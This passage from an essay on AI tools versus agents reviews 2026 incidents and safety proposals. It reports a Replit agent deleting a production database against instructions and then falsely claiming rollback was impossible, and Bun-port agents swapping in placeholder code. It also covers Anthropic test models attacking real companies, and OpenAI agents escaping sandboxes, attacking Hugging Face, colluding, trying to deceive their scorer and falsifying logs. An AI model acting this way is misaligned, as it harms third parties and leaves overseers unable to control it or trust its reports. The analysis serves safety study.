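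That test took less than five years. By August 2026, Claude Code ran most commands without asking by default. Karnofsky was right that a very general AI could exist without acting, which many of his critics hadn't expected, but developers soon let it act.

Some older fears also looked dated by 2023. In one well-known story, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make certain it is full. People pointed out that a language model has enough common sense to avoid this. The failures of 2026 mostly support this point, since the agents usually understood what people wanted.

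### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and it is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Another language, Rust, has a compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, that rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to translate it into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

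Bun then had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting the rest. One copy of Claude translated a file, and two others saw only the resulting change and had to look for reasons it was wrong. About 64 copies worked at once. The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

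None of that draft worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and the agents fixed them, ran Bun's tests and fixed what failed. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. This is good evidence for Gwern's claim about capability, because the same model did far better once it could run its code and see the result. But the agents needed authority only over a copy of the code and a machine for testing it, and Sumner merged the code himself.

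The port also supports the economic argument. It took 6,778 commits, or recorded changes. If Sumner had spent ten minutes approving each one, he would have needed 141 eight-hour days.

The agents caused trouble even in this confined setting. About two minutes into the full run, some of them used version-control commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Some of Bun's own tests exhausted the machine's resources. Requests were not enough to prevent this, so he had the operating system limit the memory and processing power the tests could use.

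The result was checkable mostly for conventional reasons. The tests existed before the port and weren't written in Zig, so they worked on both versions. They contain over a million separate checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them, and he confirmed that they were really running, a sensible precaution because the agents had already answered one request with placeholders. The old program also served as an almost complete specification, since any unplanned difference in behaviour was a fault. Most importantly, the agents produced ordinary source code, which people can read, test and restore like any other code.

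The two AI reviewers offer weaker protection than two independent people would, because copies of one model may overlook the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Sumner read much of the code himself and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, but one person can't read a million new lines in 11 days.

He knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks similar in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a result and performed a necessary step. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the step was removed too. The programmers' own version kept the check and worked correctly.

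Anthropic has used the Rust version inside Claude Code since 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. This confirms that people use the Rust version, but it could still have serious bugs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he praises. When he wrote in July, Bun's other users could get the Rust version only as a trial.

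### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could run commands on the production database, which held real records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the database. It then incorrectly reported that a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin recovered the data when he tried one.

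The only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation, which a learned system may not follow. Least privilege would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did, because an agent that is still developing an application doesn't need permission to delete live data. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's description of its own reasoning is weak evidence.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan, which would make it close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

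### Anthropic's open connection

AI companies test how well a new model can attack computers so that they know which safeguards it needs. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

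The models were allowed to attack machines on a simulated network, by any method, until they found a hidden piece of text called a flag. They ran without the monitoring and classifiers that protect Anthropic's public products, so safety depended on the network being closed. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

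In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so in four runs it attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

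Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its surroundings). That is a fair account of how the models got out, since testing the connection beforehand could have prevented all six intrusions. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had identified as real. Anthropic accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. It also warns against concluding from three cases that newer models behave better.

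Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of them. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and said it would monitor test runs continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training.

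### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had a similar assignment but no open internet connection. Each could run commands on a *sandbox*, an isolated computer, and install software from an internal server. In the test, ExploitGym, they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI relied on the sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had not applied the safeguards of its public products and was not running the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

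Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on them. The agents had not learned when to stop, although Gwern's proof assumes that an agent has.

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note for others on the shared server on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this, but the people responsible for incidents didn't grasp its significance. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that it could continue. Heavy use by the agents then brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

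Three outside researchers, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining how a group of AI agents had behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of source code.

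Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of one of its research clusters, and the company connected the two events the next day.

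The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. Greenblatt (2026) says they had found a general way to produce the flags within four hours. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. They went to Hugging Face largely to look for clues about that check, but OpenAI had never installed one.

The agents understood their instructions. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that the goal was still to find a solution. Another hesitated until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part.

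Some agents also tampered with the record of what they had done, so logging works with a learned system only if the system can't access the log. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small trials, though the investigators note that more extensive tampering would be harder to detect.

### What the developers and the outsiders concluded

OpenAI blames several habits that the models learned in training. The main one is *reward hacking*, getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. The models also persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI considers the combination of these habits with impossible tasks "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and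 that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

OpenAI made both estimates afterwards. The first is for monitors that it had improved with knowledge of the incident, and the second comes from a separate test that it created after the attack. A hundredfold reduction might also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 finds a way out, and that a company runs 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one gets out is

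*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰*,

or about 86%. If the agents really are separate, about two get out on average. If one of them can post instructions on a message board, any of the other 19,999 may follow. These numbers are invented, but hundreds of agents did join the real attack after a few had found the way in.

OpenAI describes agents trying to look up solutions, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. The motive matters because a company can hide answers from agents that only want answers, while agents that go after whatever judges them will study every new check as well. The investigators' reading is more likely, given the messages about deceiving the scorer and that many agents already had their flags.

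Their inquiry had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything else important that it removed. They could not run the main model, and they were not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit they considered how their wording might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. The government investigators who wrote the reports on Überlingen and Tempe did not need an invitation from the companies.

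Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst of them, with access to the models and the training data. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many runs went well.

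### Which failures would ordinary practice have prevented?

| | Ordinary practice that was missing | How the system got past a working safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | keep a developing agent away from live data | it didn't need to, since it already had access |
| Anthropic | check that the network is closed, watch the runs | it didn't need to, since the connection was open |
| OpenAI | act on the May and June warnings, run the existing monitors, give each workload its own login | it found unknown flaws, shared them, and got out again a day after the repair |

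An ordinary company with a careful checklist could have avoided the failures at Replit and Anthropic. The incident at OpenAI is harder to classify. A conventional incident procedure might well have required OpenAI to stop the tests in June, which would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI did follow good practice when it repaired the server in July, and the repair lasted only about a day.

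The agents at OpenAI had permission to do little more than use a sandbox and install software. Engineers normally infer what a program can do from its permissions. This is reasonable for a payment service, which will never look for flaws in its surroundings, but a system that can find such flaws may be able to do more than its permissions allow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concludes, more conventionally, that least privilege and isolation matter as much as ever but no single control is fully reliable. The two views are compatible, and OpenAI is changing both how it trains models and how it confines them.

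### Pauses and a shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If an alarm is in the most severe category, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had been free to let the run continue. OpenAI is also rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

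These measures did not contain every agent. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent in a training run that got past network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The response was quick compared with the two months of missed warnings before July, but it came after the agent had reached the internet.

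Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for public release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Engineers normally hold back a product that fails a requirement, but this requirement is unusual. The makers of a payment service or a route planner can enforce its scope from outside, so they don't have to rely on the program to stay within it.

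## Can a highly capable system be kept a tool by design?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it couldn't rely on the model to stay within its authorised scope. A tool would largely avoid that problem, since it is authorised only to report an answer. Karnofsky's critics doubted that a very capable program could stay a tool. Their objections concerned his account of the report it would write, how easily it could be connected to other programs, and how it would search for answers.

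### What should the program put in its report?

The last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode calls a function named `report`. Yudkowsky objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that nobody had said how this function would work. A program can report a route by showing a map, but people would ask a very capable program about cancer treatments or national budgets, and it would have to choose which consequences to mention. To choose well, it would need to estimate what the user believes and how each possible explanation would change those beliefs. It would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user, much as an agent chooses its actions for their effect on the world.

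Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that hearing this will lead the patient to commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky expected other scoring rules to fail too. A program that scored answers only by how good their outcomes were might tell the user a useful lie, and one that scored them by the user's happiness might talk the user into taking drugs.

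Karnofsky replies that his program has no instruction to maximise anything through its report. It scores the patient's options and displays the best one. If it misinterpreted the request as badly as Bur's program did, it might rank suicide first. That would be a terrible answer, but the patient could see that the program had got the request wrong. Bur's program is more dangerous because it scores sentences by what the patient will do after reading them.

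Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, stated this difference precisely. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two ways to optimise advice. Let *V* be the value of the result if the user follows the advice, and *p* the probability that the user follows it. If doing nothing is worth zero, an adviser built to get results maximises

*p × V*.

Drexler's preferred adviser maximises only *V*, the value of a plan if the user adopts it. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points, and a candid description would persuade 40% of users while a flattering one would persuade 90%. An adviser that also counted the chance of persuading the user would score 40 points for candour and 90 for flattery, so it would flatter. Drexler's adviser would score 100 either way, so it has no incentive to manipulate users or to be candid, and its developers still need a separate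 standard of accuracy for the description. Drexler would also have it offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, because people often can't say beforehand how they would weigh these against each other.

This is a good reply for a program whose display code people wrote. But language models learn to answer partly from people's ratings, so their training does reward an answer for its effect on the reader. Gwern notes that raters readily accept answers that are fluent but wrong. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, which was a mild case of what Yudkowsky feared.

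Commercial software had already moved in this direction. YouTube's recommendation program only puts videos on a screen. Gwern quotes one of its developers on a change that made it consider the later effects of its suggestions, instead of only predicting what people would watch next. The developer called it the largest single launch improvement in two years, because "we can really lead the users toward a different state". Gwern suspects that Google also tests versions of Maps on its users to see which get the most use. If so, Google has partly optimised Karnofsky's own example for its effect on drivers.

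Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to any tool that learns from its users' reactions. Developers could avoid much of the problem by scoring the plan and the accuracy of the report separately, without considering whether the user liked either. But Drexler himself expected competition to favour systems with more appealing advice.

### A plan that nobody can check

Even an honest report may not help a person decide. Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why a player should move a pawn. The full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program might also output a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, when no human could work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. If the developers then require plans that people find understandable, the program is again choosing its output for its effect on people.

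People often check things they can't work out, though. A laboratory could make the protein and try it on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers. Drug companies already do this with drugs whose effects nobody can calculate. Like a staged release, this works because the first trial puts little at risk. It would not work for a plan to release an insect that spreads a new gene through every wild population, since the first trial might be irreversible.

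*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests another check, in which people ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly check a random sample of the program's answers. They have to choose the sample after the program has answered, because a program that could predict which questions they would check might answer those differently.

If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all correct, people can say with 95% confidence that the program is wrong less than about 3 times in 1,000. That is useful for everyday advice. But a program that lied once in 10,000 answers would still have a 90% chance of passing, and one lie could be enough if it concerned something important. The method also excludes questions that people could never answer themselves, which are the ones they would most want the program's help with.

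The paper also proposes asking several different AIs the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie works only if they all tell it. But AIs trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

The paper treats persuasion as a serious danger, citing experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out. He succeeded in three of five attempts, even though the other person would have received $10 for refusing. He never published the conversations, and a real guard would have more than $10 to lose, but a highly capable AI might also be more persuasive than a human.

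The paper nevertheless considers an oracle strictly safer than an AI that acts, partly because people agree much more about what a safe oracle would be. Libertarians and communists would want to build very different values into a machine that ran the world, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. This is a strong argument for the tool design, because a short specification is easier to get right. The specification can't be completely neutral, since any answer has to leave things out and people disagree about which consequences matter. Still, a reader who distrusts the selection can ask another question, which is harder to do with a machine that has already acted.

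### The loop around the tool

Tallinn's objection, that a "master" program could carry out a tool's answers, would apply even if the report were perfect. His example, in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, was one that tries to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. In pseudocode it might look like this:

```
while (true) {
    $packet = ask_tool("Which data should I send to the internet
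                        to leave the least oxygen in the air?");
    send($packet);
}
```

The first line makes the program repeat forever. Each time, the program sends the tool a question and then sends the answer to the internet. The two programs together are an agent, and no person decides anything after the loop starts. Tallinn pointed out that this could happen through a bug as well as on purpose.

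Karnofsky had some doubts about how much a program could do just by sending data, compared with a well-funded person who has a body, but he thought it would probably find a way. His main reply was that people were the greater danger. A reckless owner could ask for weapons without needing a loop, and he thought the first to do so would probably win. Research on making AI friendly wouldn't help against that owner, who would have no interest in using it. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks by other people. Tallinn answered that even someone who only wanted power could destroy the world by accident, through a mistake in the loop or an ambiguous question.

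Tallinn and Karnofsky also discussed a loop that prompts the tool to improve its own code and then installs the result. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions of an AI to build later ones, as programmers use compilers to compile new versions of the compiler. Karnofsky agreed that developers would use tools this way, but he pictured people directing the work throughout. He also thought that a program might cure diseases long before it could improve its own ability to predict, because human intelligence had taken millions of years of trial and error to develop.

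Tallinn's objection has held up. A coding agent such as Claude Code is built around this kind of loop, in which a language model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Nothing inside a model can guarantee that nobody will build such a loop around it. Karnofsky's reply identifies a second danger but doesn't remove the first. The engineers who connected OpenAI's agents to a command line did not want to attack Hugging Face.

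The defence against turning a tool into an agent has to be outside the tool. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who sends it questions, limit how many they send, and refuse connections from programs that act on the answers. It loses this control if it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can write a program that runs the model and acts on its answers. Whether a person decides what to do with the answers therefore depends on the whole installation, not only on the model.

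### The search inside the tool

In the same emails, Tallinn suggested that anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle test the design by considering what it would do if asked a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem in mathematics. The designers would have to explain what stops the oracle from doing damage while it works on the answer.

Nick Bostrom developed this worry in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Gwern quotes the main passages. Bostrom imagines programmers who specify what counts as success and leave the program to find a solution. He sees danger both in the solutions it finds and in how it searches for them.

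A search can satisfy its criterion in a way its designers never considered. In one of Bostrom's examples, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to find a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. One successful circuit was a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on. It would have failed the test in a place without those computers.

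A real advantage of a tool is that a person who sees a solution before using it may notice something like this. But the researchers understood the radio only because they investigated it, and it was a small circuit. A more capable search can find stranger solutions, which a reviewer is less likely to understand. This part of Bostrom's objection still applies wherever nobody can check the plan.

Bostrom also argues that a sufficiently powerful program would plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. It might find that the best plan begins with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. He therefore warns that the safety of a tool may be illusory. If tools are going to behave like agents anyway, he thinks it would be better to build an agent from the start, because programmers could more easily see what it is trying to achieve.

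A route planner that uses A* manages its own search, but it can only read the map and write numbers in its memory. More computers might help it find a route sooner, but it has no instruction for buying them. A plan to get more computers does harm only if something carries it out, so calculating has to be kept separate from executing during the search as well as for the final answer.

Programmers can arrange this for A* because they wrote the search, but they don't write the search inside a learned system. Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that training is a search through possible programs, and that it may find a program that searches for something different from what the trainers wanted. *Tools versus agents* raises the related problem that developers may need to give an AI goals at some stage to make it intelligent, and would then have to be sure they had removed all those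 goals.

With learned systems, the reply therefore depends mostly on isolation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents acted in ways that resemble Bostrom's plan. They reached the internet, gained control of a research cluster and searched for the program that would evaluate them. But they could run commands from the start, so the incident doesn't show that a model that only produced text would have escaped. A tool is also easier to isolate than such agents, because it needs only enough access to read a question and return an answer, not a sandbox full of software that it could attack.

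### Drexler's AI services

Drexler wanted to avoid building a single machine that could do everything. He argued that companies develop AI to perform tasks, and that a large enough collection of separate services, including services that develop new services, could eventually do anything a general agent could. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. An agent would be one kind of product among many, and nobody would need one to make progress.

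He showed how this might work for engineering design. Someone who wants a new machine describes it to a conversational program, and another program turns the conversation into a technical specification. Others generate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, and people then compare the best designs. Each component has a limited task, and none has to improve itself or bring about some general state of the world. Engineers can test or replace one component without rebuilding the rest, as they can with ordinary software.

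The tasks are bounded too, because a design project has a budget, a deadline and a limited purpose. Drexler contrasts this with an example by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which someone tells a superintelligent machine to cure cancer and it steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler would divide the research among many programs, with people overseeing the work. Each program would do one part of it, such as predicting how a molecule binds to a protein, and theft or kidnapping would not help with that task.

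He accepted that competition would push people to give software control of fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, but he expected people to stay in charge of slower and more important ones. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. Karnofsky made the same argument, which is most convincing where a decision takes weeks anyway.

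Drexler's forecast about separate programs has held up badly. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explained his reasoning by observing that Google Translate and AlphaGo were different AIs, and that nobody had any reason to write one program that did both jobs. Companies have since found good reasons to train one large model for thousands of jobs, including translation and programming. Bostrom had already given one such reason in 2014, arguing that nobody could write special software for every task in a modern economy before the tasks changed.

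People still apply part of this idea when they give a general model a bounded task. In Sumner's port of Bun, each copy of Claude either translated code or reviewed it. But the same general model did both jobs, and the limits on each copy came from its instructions and permissions. This was less safe than using a program that could only translate code, because a model that ignored its instructions would still have had all its other abilities.

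Drexler also argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The 1,200 agents that traded messages at OpenAI are some evidence against this, because they cooperated without anyone asking them to. However, they were all working on the same kind of test and could all reach one shared server, a setup that a designer of services could avoid. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services needed further study.

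### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more direct way to build a tool. Their *Scientist AI* would be designed to explain the world without acting in it. It has two parts. A *world model* forms theories that could account for the available data, and an *inference machine* uses these theories to answer questions. *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that the system gives several possible answers, with a probability for each.

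It could advise people directly, or it could act as a guardrail that decides whether to let an agent's next action go ahead. For the guardrail, the inference machine calculates the probability of harm under each theory and weights it by how likely the theory is, given the data:

*P(harm) = sum over theories of P(harm if the theory is true) × P(theory)*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the folder holds temporary copies, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that it holds the only copies of some records, in which case the chance of harm is 50%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. If the company has set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A program that used only the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

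In a 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues studied a more cautious version that uses the most worrying theory that is still plausible. In this example, it would put the risk at 50%. They proved that the true risk is no higher than such an estimate under certain conditions, including that the true theory is among those the system considers. The cautious version blocks more harmless actions, so operators may be tempted to turn it off.

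The formula is easy to apply with two theories, but a system that had to consider every theory about the world could never finish the sum, so Bengio's group trains neural networks to approximate it. The proof doesn't automatically cover the approximation. A network may give a low probability to the one theory that matters, and nobody can detect this by reading its weights. This is probably the most serious technical objection to the proposal, because a guardrail is most valuable in unfamiliar situations, where approximations are least reliable.

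*AI and World Models* points out that Bengio's proposal doesn't clearly define how much of the world the model must cover. A model that has to judge whether an email will do harm needs to predict how people will react to it, and that ability could also help someone write a manipulative email. Tallinn's loop works on a Scientist AI too, since anyone who can ask about the effects of actions can search for an action with the effect they want.

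In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build the system, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn. Bengio told the Guardian that LawZero would first have to show that the method works, starting from openly available models, and that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. The company with the best agent would therefore need an equally good Scientist AI before releasing that agent, but the most capable models of 2026, such as Astra, come from developers that train them to act. The theory is further along than the evidence, which doesn't yet include a test on a system as capable as Astra.

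The Scientist AI is a tool in Karnofsky's sense when it advises a person, and an interlock when it filters an agent's actions. The agent still acts without anyone's approval, so adding the interlock doesn't turn the agent into a tool.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, aims for a quantitative guarantee that whatever a system does will be safe, and focuses less on whether the system acts. This requires a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

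For example, a hospital might want a learned program to adjust a painkiller pump overnight. The world model describes how the drug builds up in the blood and slows breathing. The specification requires the probability that a patient stops breathing to stay below one in a million. The verifier then tries to prove that this holds for every dose the program could choose. If it can't, the hospital keeps using a simple fixed rate.

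Like any proof, this one holds only if its assumptions do. This was the central point of Andrew Dickson's 2024 LessWrong essay on the limits of formal verification. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world accurate and detailed enough to prove the strong claims people want to make about AI.

Supporters can answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. The pump's model can cover a range of drug reactions wide enough to include every patient, so a proof that holds for the whole range also holds for the real patient. This works when the range is fairly narrow. For an agent that sends emails, a range wide enough to include every possible response would include some disasters, so the verifier would reject nearly every email. The approach therefore looks promising for pumps but much less so for general assistants.

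Engineers have verified some small learned systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that does a similar job to TCAS. For example, they proved that in certain situations the network never advises that there is no danger. Each network had 300 neurons, while a large language model has billions of weights and no comparably clear specification.

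Progress on the proofs has been faster. The vericoding benchmark of 2025 showed that language models could already write many small programs and prove them correct, and the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Dalrymple's approach with a £59 million programme. These advances reduce the work of verification but help less with the world model, because a proof checker can't establish whether a description of a patient is true.

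The proposals differ most in what they ask of a person:

| Tool condition | AI services | Scientist AI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculating and executing are separate | services that plan can be separate from those that act | yes, it only answers questions | not required |
| 2. Fixed data or safe gathering | each service gets what its task needs | it can suggest experiments for people to run | only if the specification demands it |
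| 3. A report people can use | options with costs, benefits and risks | several answers with probabilities | a proof, which mainly helps specialists |
| 4. A person decides | for slow, important choices | yes as an adviser, no as a guardrail | people approve the model and the specification beforehand |
| 5. Review dropped only once proven | depends on the operator | depends on the operator | the proof replaces the review |

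Developers could also combine these approaches. A Scientist AI might supply the world model that a verifier needs, and a narrow service would be easier to verify than a general assistant. But if the world model is a neural network, developers still have to find its errors before relying on a proof that depends on it.

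## Can safety engineering be applied to highly capable AI?

Companies already sell agents that have not been proven safe, and the engineers who install them need a way to find out what could go wrong. A fault tree doesn't help much, because it requires a probability for each failure, and nobody can say how often a language model will choose a harmful command in an unfamiliar situation.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, needs no such probabilities. It builds on Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it. The handbook describes a navy pilot who, following a test plan, tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. The software worked as its designers intended, but apparently nobody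 knew that it could swap missiles. STPA looks for accidents like this one as well as those that begin with a broken part.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at a lower cost. But they developed STPA, and for evidence they refer readers to workshop presentations.

### A coding agent with access to a live database

Suppose the online shop with the payment service now has a coding agent to maintain its software. The agent can run commands on the live database of customers' orders. The analysts begin with the losses that the shop and its customers would find unacceptable, and then list the hazards that could lead to them:

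- **L1:** the shop or its customers lose money.
- **L2:** strangers learn customers' private details.
- **L3:** the shop can't take orders.
- **H1:** orders in the live database are missing or wrong (L1, L3).
- **H2:** customers' details are somewhere outsiders can read them (L2).
- **H3:** the database is too slow to serve the shop (L3).

The analysts do not name the agent in any of the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components this early, because "the agent disobeys" is only one possible cause of missing orders, and analysts who start there may overlook an engineer's typing mistake. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "orders in the live database must be complete and correct". They also add constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if orders go missing, the shop must notice and restore them.

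Next they draw the control structure, in which commands go down and information comes back up.

```
Manager
   ↓ deadlines, rules           ↑ progress reports
Engineer
   ↓ tasks, approvals, stop     ↑ the agent's summaries, logs
Coding agent
   ↓ commands                   ↑ results, error messages
Gateway
   ↓ permitted commands         ↑ results
Live database
```

The gateway is an ordinary program that passes on or refuses the agent's commands. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of whatever it controls. The analysts can ask the engineer what she believes about the database, but they can't read the agent's process model from its weights. They therefore have to assume it may be wrong and check what information the agent receives.

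They then ask when each command in the diagram could cause a hazard. Thomas (2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control, and the table shows how these apply to two of the commands.

| Kind of unsafe control | The agent deletes old test orders | The engineer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | test orders stay in the live database and the warehouse ships them | she lets the agent go on deleting real orders |
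| Someone gives an unsafe command | the agent deletes real orders too | she stops it while it is moving orders, and some end up in neither place |
| The command comes too early or too late | the agent deletes orders before the backup has finished | she stops it after the orders have gone |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | the deletion blocks the database for an hour | a scheduled task restarts the agent before anyone has repaired the data |

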